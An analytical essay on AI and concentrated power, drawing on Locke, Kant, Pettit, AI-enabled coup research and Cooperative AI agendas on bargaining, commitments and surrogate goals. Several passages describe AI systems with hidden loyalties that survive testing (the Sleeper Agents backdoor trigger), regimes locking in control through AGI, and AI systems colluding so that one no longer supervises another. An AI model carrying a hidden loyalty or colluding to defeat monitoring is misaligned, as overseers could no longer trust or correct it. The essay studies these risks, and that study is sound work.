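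Locke admits that absolute monarchies have laws and judges that stop subjects from harming one another. He doubts that this shows any love for the subjects, since an owner also stops his animals from injuring each other if he profits from their work. Hobbes had made a similar point in the monarch's favour, arguing that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. They disagree about how far to trust the ruler, but both assume that he needs his subjects, which might no longer be true with advanced AI.

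Kant extended the worry from kings to world powers. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he prefers separate states, even though they are always liable to fight, to a single power that has absorbed the rest. He expects laws to lose their force as a government's territory grows, until a "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. If so, a world monarchy would not keep the peace for long. This part of the argument is weaker now, because governments in 1795 sent their orders by horse and ship, whereas AI officials could apply the same rules everywhere at once. A modern world despotism might last much longer than Kant expected, which makes it more worrying.

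Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant's ideal was a world federation with the power to enforce its laws, and that he objected only to forcing states into it. Kant thought even a despotic state was an improvement for individuals in a state of nature, who have no legal system to lose, but states already have laws of their own. If the strongest state could force the others to join, it would set the terms and might destroy republican institutions that work. Kant's objection applies even when the conquered state is a tyranny, because its people may want to be rid of their despot without wanting to join the conqueror. On Kleingeld's reading, a dominant actor that won an AI race would be wrong to impose its laws on everyone, even if it governed well.

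A dominant actor might also not govern well for long. In a note to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant points out that Marcus Aurelius was an excellent emperor but was succeeded by Commodus, a terrible one. A good ruler therefore doesn't prove that the form of government is good. If each new ruler has a 5 percent chance of being terrible, the chance that at least one of 20 successive rulers will be is 64 percent.

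The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to Marcus Aurelius too. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual example, a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone but has a legal right to whip him at any time. Pettit thinks this slave has very little freedom, though the slave would have a good deal if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Pettit imagines someone facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. By this standard, even Bostrom's barely noticeable superintelligence would make everyone unfree if it could interfere whenever it liked.

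Critics reply that Pettit's definition is too demanding. In any society, a large enough group could band together and oppress somebody, so the definition may imply that nobody is ever free. One way to save his point is to treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people would have to cooperate for the oppression to happen. In a working democracy, a government that wanted to jail its opponents would need the help of thousands of police officers, judges and officials, but with advanced AI it might need almost nobody.

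### Rulers who don't need helpers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this kind of obstacle to a coup, even in established democracies.

The most direct way for a leader to seize power is to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. This need not look like a coup at first. A government might automate its army and tax offices because machines are cheaper, and require the machines to obey the chain of command, which ends with the president. If the president later ordered them to ignore an election result, no human officer would be in a position to refuse.

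Creating a hidden loyalty doesn't require official authority. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, might train a system to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. The army would buy the system, which might then help to train its own successors and pass the loyalty on. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave some evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive testing. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and this behaviour persisted through standard safety training. The experiment shows that a behaviour can be hidden, but a trigger like this is much simpler than a lasting loyalty to a person, so whether a whole plot could stay hidden remains unknown.

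A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself. If AI did most AI research, one project might pull far ahead of the others within months, and its leaders might be the only people able to use its systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could gain influence for some time before they needed to break any law.

All three routes reduce the number of people who have to know about the plot. If a coup needs 500 participants and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.7 percent. With 20 participants, the chance is 82 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures are unreliable, but secrecy gets much easier as the group shrinks.

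A ruler's dependence on taxpayers is another check that AI could remove. Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years, until he needed money to fight the Scots in 1640 and had to call one. A ruler whose machines produced most of the country's wealth would have no such need. The closest existing case is a government funded by oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Even oil states need some workers and soldiers, so a fully automated state would be a more extreme case than any Haber and Menaldo studied.

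Kleingeld mentions that Kant expected despotic states to reform themselves eventually, because reform would suit both the people and their rulers. That expectation also depends on rulers gaining something from a free and productive population.

Such a coup would give the plotters control of the world if it took place in a dominant actor, but only one country if it took place in one of several powers. *How to make the future better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, therefore treats coups and hegemony as parts of one problem. It recommends keeping democracies from turning autocratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and keeping autocracies from becoming hegemonic. Helping a democracy become dominant first might serve the last of these aims, but that democracy would then be the most valuable target for a coup, and its AI systems would be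 the best tools for carrying one out.

### How a regime could become permanent

Past tyrannies ended because rulers died, heirs had different aims, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, examines how AI could remove each of these causes. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. So a locked-in society can keep changing, as long as the range of its possible long-run outcomes has shrunk.

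MacAskill describes how a global hegemon might lock in a constitution:

- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
- It puts the AGI in charge of the government, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy it.
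- As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court. The constitution that the AGI enforces could just as well be a dictator's list of wishes. He also imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Stalin would have no officials who privately disagreed with him, and his death would not set off a succession struggle.

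A regime might not need to frighten people. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs whose preferences somebody chose, and thinks it may become possible to choose human children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely approved of him, and would have no reason to spy on it. Pettit discusses the objection that if freedom only meant getting what one prefers, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. By Pettit's own definition, the dictator's citizens would be as unfree as any slave, even though they had the regime they preferred. Their approval would also be no evidence that the regime was good.

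All this may not be feasible. It requires reliable control over what an AGI wants, and if the original system misunderstood the constitution, every copy would share the mistake. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* calls its author's earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", though still plausible. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) say that after AGI is built, competitors might soon catch up and existing governments might cope.

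Having several powers only partly protects against lock-in. MacAskill notes that a single country could lock in its regime if it held a stable share of world power, and that outsiders might never be able to remove it if defence became much easier than attack. But people elsewhere would still live under other governments, whereas a dominant actor would extend the same regime to everyone.

Lock-in matters so much because it multiplies the loss from abusive government in the break-even rule. A regime with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.01 percent, the regime would last 10,000 years on average and do 200 times as much total harm, even if the harm it did each year stayed the same.

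### If only one AI in ten were safe

The dominant actor might also be an AI that nobody controls. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong suggests that human power grabs make this more likely. People who seize a country with AI have to trust the AI to do it, and they can't easily use other people to keep the AI in check.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humanity should prefer a world with many superintelligent AIs to a world with one, because it would be safer. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10 percent chance of being safe, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also join coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, as small states do with large ones.

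The conclusion depends on how many friendly AIs it takes to protect people. The next table shows the chance of getting enough of them if each AI has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned.

| Number of AIs | One aligned AI is enough | A majority must be aligned | All must be aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
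| 20 | 88% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

If one friendly AI can protect humanity from all the others, having more AIs is safer. If protection takes a friendly majority, a single AI is safer, because a friendly minority of one in ten will nearly always lose. And if any hostile AI could kill everyone alone, for instance with an engineered disease, each additional AI adds to the danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if "a critical mass" of the AIs are aligned, but they don't specify that threshold in the experiment. They also argue in the same draft that attacking will probably be easier than defending, which suggests that the threshold may be high.

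The case for having several AIs also relies on the law of large numbers, which requires their chances of being aligned to be at least partly independent. Developers use similar training methods, read the same research and sometimes copy one another's models. If five AIs each had a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance of having at least one ally would be 41 percent if those chances were independent. If the AIs were so similar that either all five were aligned or none were, it would be 10 percent, the same as with a single AI. If there were an even chance of either situation, it would be about 25 percent.

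Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of a war between AIs. In the favourable case, where there are five independent AIs and humanity needs only one as an ally, a multipolar world is still safer than a single dominant AI as long as the chance of a war that wipes out humanity is below about 76 percent. That margin is generous for a one-off risk, but the risk may recur. If such a war had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the advantage would be gone after about 140 years. The gamble on a single AI happens only once, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a single AI might be safer for this reason.

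The 10 percent figure may also differ between the two worlds. A developer without competitors would have more time for safety work, and if it used that time to raise its chance of success above 41 percent, a single AI would be safer even in the favourable case. A developer that became dominant by racing would not have had that time. The thought experiment gives only weak support for preferring many AIs, because its result depends on failures being fairly independent, minorities being effective and wars being rare, and nobody knows whether any of these conditions would hold.

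### Deaths from war and from governments

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the roughly 38 million who died in battle. He called these murders "democide", which includes massacres, deadly labour camps and deliberate famines but excludes soldiers killed in battle. He later raised his estimate for the whole century to 262 million, mainly because he decided to count the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward and many more deaths under colonial rule.

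Rummel's figures are disputed, but if they were right, they would be a strong reason to fear governments more than wars. He collected high and low published estimates and settled on a number in between, so a wildly exaggerated estimate could raise his result. Tomislav Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia and found that they relied on unreliable sources and were much too high. For the Soviet Union, Rummel gave about 62 million, while many historians who have used the Soviet archives put the number at 20 million or fewer.

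His comparison also counts many wartime killings as killings by governments. He attributes about 27 million murders to Nazi Germany and Japan, most of which took place during the Second World War and might not have happened without it. Lowering the Soviet figure to 20 million and counting those 27 million as deaths from war would bring the totals to about 100 million for governments and 65 million for war. Adding civilians who died of hunger and disease in wartime would narrow the gap further. The record therefore supports the claim that governments have killed on roughly the same scale as wars, but not that they have been four times as deadly.

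Rummel's more durable finding is that most of the killing was done by regimes without effective checks, and that democracies killed far fewer of their own citizens. This is evidence about concentrated power rather than unipolar outcomes, but it suggests that a dominant actor with real checks could be much safer than one without them. A powerful state can also kill on a vast scale without fighting a major war, as China did in the Great Leap Forward famine, which killed tens of millions of people.

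Outsiders ended some of the worst of these regimes by force, which nobody could do to a dominant actor. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, and stopped when Vietnam invaded and drove them from power. If we judged only by the number of wars, that invasion would count purely as a loss.

There has never been an AI war or a world government, so the largest possible losses can only be estimated by reasoning. Suppose that a war between AI powers would kill a billion people, and that an abusive world regime would kill 0.1 percent of a constant population of 8 billion each year, or 8 million people. The regime would take 125 years to kill as many people as the war. It would kill 400 million if it fell after 50 years and 8 billion if it lasted 1,000. Which is worse therefore depends more on how long a regime can last than on any historical death toll.

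A war could also kill everyone, and many people consider extinction worse than any regime because it is permanent. Forethought argues that the loss may be less permanent than it seems. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilization eventually. He also gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50 percent, this part of the universe stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Someone who thought those other civilizations would be as good as humanity's would then count the long-term loss from extinction as 75 percent smaller. These are guesses about hundreds of millions of years, and they don't make the deaths of 8 billion people less terrible. They matter mainly to people who think the distant future outweighs everything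 else.

For people who care about how good the future is as well as whether humanity survives, a regime can do enormous damage without killing anyone. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example where humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century, but its expected future if it survives is worth only 10 percent of the best it could feasibly achieve. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 percent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while guaranteeing an excellent future if humanity survives would add 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). On this view, a comfortable dictatorship that prevented any further improvement would be a disaster.

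MacAskill adds that a dictator probably won't have good moral views and will leave nobody else to trade with. In a more divided world, people who cared about something the majority ignored could bargain for it. But a comment under *How to make the future better* raises the opposite worry, that competition in a decentralized world could derail moral and philosophical progress. Governments that fear their neighbours may neglect moral questions.

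### Malevolent rulers and extreme suffering

People whose main concern is extreme suffering might seem to have the clearest reason to favour a dominant actor, because they worry about threats between powerful AIs. Two powers can threaten only each other, but among five powers each can threaten four others, which makes 20 possible threats. A dominant actor has no equal to threaten it, and a humane one could ban cruelty everywhere, including cruelty to artificial minds if they can suffer. If there were several powers, one government could refuse to enforce the ban.

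In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann give a reason for the opposite conclusion. They define malevolence as a combination of narcissism, psychopathy, a willingness to manipulate others, and sadism, and cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They argue that people with these traits may be unusually likely to seek power and to get it. Advanced technology could then let one of them hold power permanently. If that ruler were a sadist, he would have a reason to keep hurting people even when he had nothing else to gain from it.

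An example shows where these two worries diverge. Suppose each ruler independently has a 5 percent chance of being malevolent. With a single ruler, there is a 5 percent chance that everyone lives under a malevolent one. With five equal powers, the chance that at least one has a malevolent ruler is 23 percent, but each power controls only a fifth of the world. On average, 5 percent of people live under malevolent rule in both cases.

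The comparison therefore depends on how the five powers affect one another. Five powers would be better than one if neighbours restrained a malevolent ruler by taking in refugees or threatening to intervene, but worse if that ruler tortured people to extort concessions from more humane governments. Althaus and Baumann's argument also implies that the 5 percent should be higher for a dominant actor if ruthless people are better at winning the struggle to become one. If they were twice as likely to win, the figure would be 10 percent, and five powers would be better unless threats between them roughly doubled the harm.

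Someone who gives suffering overwhelming weight could therefore favour either outcome, depending on their beliefs about threats and who tends to win. For people with more moderate views, suffering may not decide the matter. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count perhaps 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. He suspects that improving good futures should usually take priority over preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. He still lists reducing human concentration of power among the most promising areas for work, so people can have reason to worry about it without a special concern for suffering.

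### Could a dominant order stay accountable?

Most of these dangers come from power that nobody can check, but a dominant order might have checks. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, and Kant's ideal was a federation that states joined freely. A defender of dominance can argue that Locke's objection applies only to absolute rulers, because citizens of a lawful world government could appeal to the courts.

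Good laws would not be enough if one person could change what AI systems do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and that auditors check for hidden loyalties. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would not compromise all of those systems. Finally, they recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several parties instead of keeping them for a few insiders. A court or an opposition party would need advanced AI of its own to find out whether the government was misusing its systems.

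Any change to the AI's basic instructions could also require the consent of several independent bodies. Suppose nine bodies hold keys, a change needs five of them, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse its key. The chance that five or more are willing is about 0.09 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. But if one party can appoint five of the nine, or if all nine think alike, the arrangement is hardly safer than a single keyholder, which is the same weakness as in the ten-percent thought experiment.

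Enforcing a constitution too well is also dangerous. The United States Constitution of 1789 required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. Many Northerners refused to cooperate, but an AGI enforcing the original text would have caught every fugitive. An accountable order would need a way to amend its rules, and perhaps rules that expire unless people renew them. MacAskill's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep humanity's options open.

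The hardest thing to arrange is a way to remove a government that refuses to leave. Voters can dismiss a president because soldiers and officials will obey the winner of the election. If machines do those jobs, they must obey the winner too, and whoever controls them must be unable to override this. Member states could keep enough military power to resist the government, but then they could also fight one another, and the government would be less dominant than the argument for preventing conflict requires. These checks would probably be easier to build in before any one actor became dominant. For example, rival developers who agreed to build a joint system would each start with the power to refuse.

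## Do research agendas on AI conflict favour centralization or stay neutral?

A research agenda on AI conflict could favour centralization even if its stated aims are neutral about who should hold power. Researchers might measure success without considering who ends up with power, or propose tools that further strengthen those who are already powerful.

### Torges's case for a joint system

The clearest argument for centralization is in Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in March 2021. Torges compares two ways for rival developers to stop their systems from fighting. They could build separate but compatible systems, with shared features that let them bargain safely, or they could build one joint system. He thinks the joint system is preferable.

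Torges worries that two capable and well-aligned systems might disagree about what deal is acceptable. Suppose A and B can cooperate on either of two projects. The first is worth 7 to A and 2 to B, and the second is worth 4 to each. A system that maximizes the total will insist on the first project (9 against 8), and a system that values equality will insist on the second. If neither gives way, both get nothing. Greater intelligence may not help, because both standards are reasonable.

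People have the same problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If they reject it, both get nothing. Torges cites a study by Henrich and colleagues (2005) in which average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Someone used to offers of 25 percent might not realize that someone from another society would reject one.

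There is some evidence from machines too. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes experiments by Stastny and colleagues with LOLA, a learning algorithm that accounts for how an agent's behaviour affects what the other agent learns. They paired agents from separate training runs to imitate systems from separate developers. The agents still cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, but they often failed to cooperate in a game with two cooperative outcomes, where each agent preferred a different one. These were simple agents in tiny games, so we can't infer much from them about how often advanced systems would fail, but they show that learning to cooperate with a copy of oneself may not be enough to cooperate with agents trained separately.

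Torges doubts that AI systems could fix this later by agreeing on a common standard, because every standard favours somebody and choosing one is another bargaining problem. He thinks today's developers are better placed to agree, because they don't yet know which standard would favour them and so have less reason to fight over it. They could make their systems compatible by agreeing on how to reward the systems in training, or on common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations.

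A joint system would go further than an agreement on common features, because no separate AIs would be left to bargain. Torges adds that developers would find it harder to back out of a joint system, and that they would no longer have to race one another.

### Several owners of one system

The developers would share control of Torges's joint system, perhaps by having it pursue a compromise between their goals or by dividing the shares in a common company. This is very different from one developer defeating the rest.

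Shared ownership doesn't guarantee shared control, though. If a simple majority decides and one developer holds 51 percent of the votes, that developer controls the system. Requiring unanimous consent prevents this, but it lets any owner block any decision.

Some of these choices may be hard to notice. Developers often train language models on many people's judgements of which answers are better, and Hammond and colleagues report that the standard way of combining these judgements amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three owners rank three policies A, B, C and two owners rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins even though a majority ranks A first. That may be a reasonable compromise, but engineers could choose this method without realizing that they are deciding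 which owners get their way.

The number of developers who join also matters. Five equal developers with separate systems make ten pairs that could fight. If all five build a joint system, no pairs remain. If only three do, there are three systems and three pairs, but the joint system has 60 percent of the total capability and could overpower the two outsiders even if they worked together. A partial merger might therefore create a dominant actor, and the outsiders might attack before the merger was complete. Torges says that a joint system prevents bargaining between AIs only if all developers take part, and that developers often pool resources to beat another competitor.

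### How firmly Torges recommends it

Torges reaches his preference by looking only at bargaining failure. He says that a joint system would make it more important to solve the problems of shared control, and that the balance could change if these proved too hard or had worse side effects. A joint system might also speed up AI development in general. He tends to think an agreement to build one would be desirable, especially in a close race, but he leaves open for future work whether such agreements are a good idea overall.

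Torges also expects developers to lean towards compatible systems because they are easier to arrange. A joint system needs managers, voting rules and a way to make former rivals work as one team, all of which quickly gets harder as more developers join. An agreement on common features needs less enforcement. Torges thinks bargaining standards would be like driving on the left, where nobody gains by switching sides once everyone does it. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a developer might secretly train its system to bargain harder than the agreed standard allowed, and others might give way to avoid a fight.

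Torges makes the clearest case for centralization, but he doubts that it will happen in many of the situations where it might be useful. He knows of no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Joint projects such as the particle physics laboratory CERN came about mainly because the partners wanted to share costs or expertise. He thinks a joint system is most likely if there are only a few private developers and they care about the enormous stakes. Competing national projects may be far more reluctant to merge.

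### What the agendas aim for

Clifton's 2020 agenda left open whether to spread power or concentrate it, and later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk has focused on how AI systems behave. In 2022, three of its researchers singled out two promising kinds of technical work: preventing loyal AI systems from locking in a disastrous way of bargaining, and finding out how AI systems might come to want conflict. Neither requires a particular number of powers. The Center's stated aim of more cooperation between powerful AI systems would make little sense if it wanted only one such system.

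*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) discusses both central authorities that make and enforce rules and informal norms that groups enforce themselves. It points out that cryptography and automated contracts could let parties make binding agreements without a central authority, which would remove one of Hobbes's main reasons for wanting a sovereign. It leaves open whether the benefits of cooperative skill depend on how power is distributed.

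In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger organize research by the number of people or groups who delegate tasks and the number of AI systems that carry them out. "Single/single" means one person and one system, and "multi/multi" means several of each. Torges's joint system is "multi/single", because several developers would instruct one system. Critch and Krueger treat multi/single as a research area of its own and question whether single/single research is adequate, so they do not assume that one party will be in charge.

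Hammond and colleagues come closer to opposing concentration of power. They warn of "agentic inequality", in which people with stronger AI agents, or more of them, can out-negotiate and exploit everyone else, leading to a world where "might makes right". They expect this to get worse if users can buy better performance by paying for more computing power each time they use a model. They mention government subsidies for access to AI as one remedy.

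The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' survey as its first technical report. But they state that the contributors' views are not necessarily the Foundation's, so their warning about inequality doesn't show that the Foundation has an official position on power.

A researcher can hold all these aims without supporting rule by one party. But even a researcher who is sincerely neutral about power can count an outcome as a success when it leaves most people powerless.

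### Whose welfare counts as success

Hammond and colleagues' broad definition of conflict is neutral about power in a worrying way, because it treats a split of 100 to 0 as free of conflict. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, sets a more demanding standard. He considers a world in which several "principals", such as AI developers, each deploy an AI agent. Ideally, the agents would meet two conditions:

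- What they do together is best according to a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes by some mixture of total benefit, fairness and other social goals.
- No principal could do better by deploying an agent of a different design, given what the others have deployed.

The first condition can rule out the 100-to-0 split if the formula gives enough weight to fairness, so this measure of success is deliberately not neutral about who gets what. The second condition makes the agreement stable because nobody gains by leaving it.

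Clifton wants outcomes that each principal considers fair, but most people won't be principals. Suppose two developers can choose between an outcome that gives each of them 50 and the public nothing, and one that gives each of them 45 and the public 100. If only the developers count, the first outcome has the larger total and is just as equal. The second is better only if the public's payoff counts too. Clifton's "other social desiderata" could include that payoff, but they don't have to.

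The second condition doesn't protect the public either, because only developers can threaten to deploy a different agent if they dislike an agreement. Concentrated power could therefore pass Clifton's test if the principals agreed to it and wrote the welfare function themselves.

### Who gains from credible commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk and others in the field want AI systems to be able to make promises that rivals can believe. This could solve commitment problems, but its effect on the balance of power depends on whether both sides can make such promises.

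Clifton assigns payoffs to the game of Chicken. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. Without commitments, in one equilibrium each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time, so they crash 1 percent of the time and each gets −0.1 on average.

Suppose A can now commit to going straight, and B can see this but can't commit itself. B will swerve, so A gets 1 and B gets −1. Crashes fall from 1 percent to none, but A is 1.1 better off and B is 0.9 worse off. A can now take what it wants from B whenever they meet, but someone who looked only at crashes would call this a success. Hammond and colleagues say more generally that the ability to commit, if used carefully, makes whoever has it more powerful.

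A weak actor can also use commitments to resist a strong one. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead. This made it harder for anyone to disarm the country with a surprise attack on its leadership. Such a system could help keep the world multipolar, but it could also cause a catastrophe if it misread a warning.

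Commitments that bind both sides are less likely to favour one of them. Clifton describes an idea by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in which two players each submit a program that can read the other's code. In Clifton's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets −1. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Both players are 1 better off than if they had both defected, and neither has gained power over the other.

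Dafoe and colleagues suggest that mutual agreements, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. But research on either kind of commitment could easily help with the other, and Clifton acknowledges in his agenda that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more common and effective.

### Shared rules for bargaining

A shared bargaining rule is useful only when at least two parties can refuse a deal, and so only in a world that is not fully centralized. In collaborative game specification, a version from the Center on Long-Term Risk, AI systems first agree on a common model of their dispute, including how believable each side's threats are. They can then apply a formal rule to the model instead of arguing about what is acceptable.

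Such a rule may prevent a war without making the parties more equal. When A had a 95 percent chance of winning a war over 100 units, Nash's bargaining solution gave A 95 of them. An accurate shared model would let both sides see how weak B was and settle on those terms without fighting. A rule that always divided the prize equally would protect B, but A would have little reason to accept that rule once it knew it was stronger.

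This makes timing important. Developers who choose a rule while still unsure who will be ahead may prefer one that protects the weaker side, since any of them might turn out to be weaker. But waiting for a clear leader makes agreement easier in one respect, because the others can adapt to the leader's rule. Torges thinks coordination is close to guaranteed only in that case, and adds that such a leader might gain a decisive advantage anyway.

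One of Torges's proposals shows how a safety measure could favour the first developer. Regulators could require developers to test every new system against existing ones before release. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the first, so everyone's systems would be compatible. But the first developer could choose a rule that suited it, and Torges warns that this might encourage developers to race.

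### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an AI system adopts so that others will direct threats at that goal instead of at something the system really cares about. For example, the system might act as though it badly wanted nobody to press a certain button. If a threat then fails and the threatener carries it out, they press the button and nobody suffers.

Clifton's agenda gives payoffs for an ordinary threat. The last row below adds the surrogate goal, with the small simplification that threatening the button takes the same resources as threatening the real goal.

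| What happens after a threat | Target gets | Threatener gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target gives in | −5 | 5 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener harms its real goal | −10 | −2 |
| The target refuses, and the threatener presses the button | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the target refuses 20 percent of the time. On average, it loses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 per threat without a surrogate goal and 0.8 × 5 = 4 with one. The threatener gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 either way, so it has no reason to object.

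However, the target must be able to commit to reacting to threats against the button exactly as it would to threats against what it values, and the threatener must be able to verify this. Otherwise, the target would be tempted to refuse every time, because refusing no longer harms anything it values, and the threatener would do better by threatening the real goal. The scheme also fails if it encourages too many threats. In this example, the benefit disappears if threats become 50 percent more common. Clifton therefore wants a surrogate goal that adds little incentive to make threats.

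Surrogate goals would leave the distribution of power roughly as it was. They require a threatener and a target, but the two need not be equally powerful. A strong actor that could extort 5 units from a weak one 80 percent of the time could still do so, but it would do less damage when the weak one refused. This is a large benefit to someone mainly concerned about extreme suffering, because the worst threats would be directed at something harmless to lose, but it does little for someone who objects to domination, because the target is almost as badly off as before.

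### Training against spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk also studies how AI systems might come to want to harm others for its own sake. It suggests that such desires may have evolved in humans because they helped people punish rule-breakers, show that they would accept heavy losses to win a dispute, or gain an advantage over rivals. Groups that harmed outsiders may also have done better. AI systems that compete in training might face similar pressures. Developers could try to avoid training environments that reward spite, or search for situations in which a system behaves spitefully and train it not to.

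Training AI systems against spite would be useful under any distribution of power. Two equal powers would be less likely to reject a deal just to hurt each other. A single dominant AI would have one less reason to be cruel, which matters more when nobody can stop it. This training could make a dominant actor less frightening, but it doesn't help anyone become dominant.

If an AI system is known to enjoy revenge, its rivals may be afraid to provoke it. A developer that removed this trait while its rivals kept it might lose some bargaining power, so rivals would have reason to remove it together. They might also want to keep some willingness to punish, because punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. The difficulty is training a system to punish broken agreements without wanting to hurt anyone more than that requires.

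### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperative skills can concentrate power when some actors have them and others don't. Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with copies of itself, is a small example. Suppose three players each play one prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. If everyone defects, each gets −4 in total. If two of them adopt the program and the third keeps defecting, the two insiders get −3 each and the outsider still gets −4, so it is now worse off than they are. If the outsider cooperated instead, it would get −6, because both insiders would defect against it.

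The outsider could escape by copying the program, but a real coalition might prevent this, for example by making cooperation depend on a secret key. Dafoe and colleagues mention that greater cohesion within one country can endanger its rivals, and that criminals also benefit from tools that help strangers trust one another. According to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that cooperation between AIs can harm third parties.

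Sometimes the victims are people who benefit from competition. Many German petrol stations began using algorithms to set prices in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that this raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Algorithms may learn that high prices are profitable even if nobody tells them to collude. More advanced systems could collude in ways that are harder to detect. Hammond and colleagues also worry that some markets could end up with fewer firms.

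Collusion could also weaken protections against a seizure of power. A government that buys AI from several suppliers is safer from a hidden loyalty in one supplier's system, but only if the other systems don't help to conceal it. Many plans for AI safety use one system to supervise another. Hammond and colleagues warn that these plans fail if the two systems collude, and that researchers have rarely tested the plans against collusion.

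Cooperation can protect against a dominant actor too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends Cooperative AI partly because groups of AI systems could restrain a power-seeking one, and because cooperation makes several forms of lock-in less likely. Suppose one actor has 40 percent of the world's power and six others have 10 percent each. The strongest could defeat any of the others separately, but the six together have 60 percent and could resist it. However, if the strongest wins over two of them, its coalition has 60 percent and can dominate the remaining four. Better cooperation makes both coalitions easier to form.

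Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall if many actors share in them. They call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. They reason that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. Any gains in the ability to coerce should largely cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither gets an advantage.

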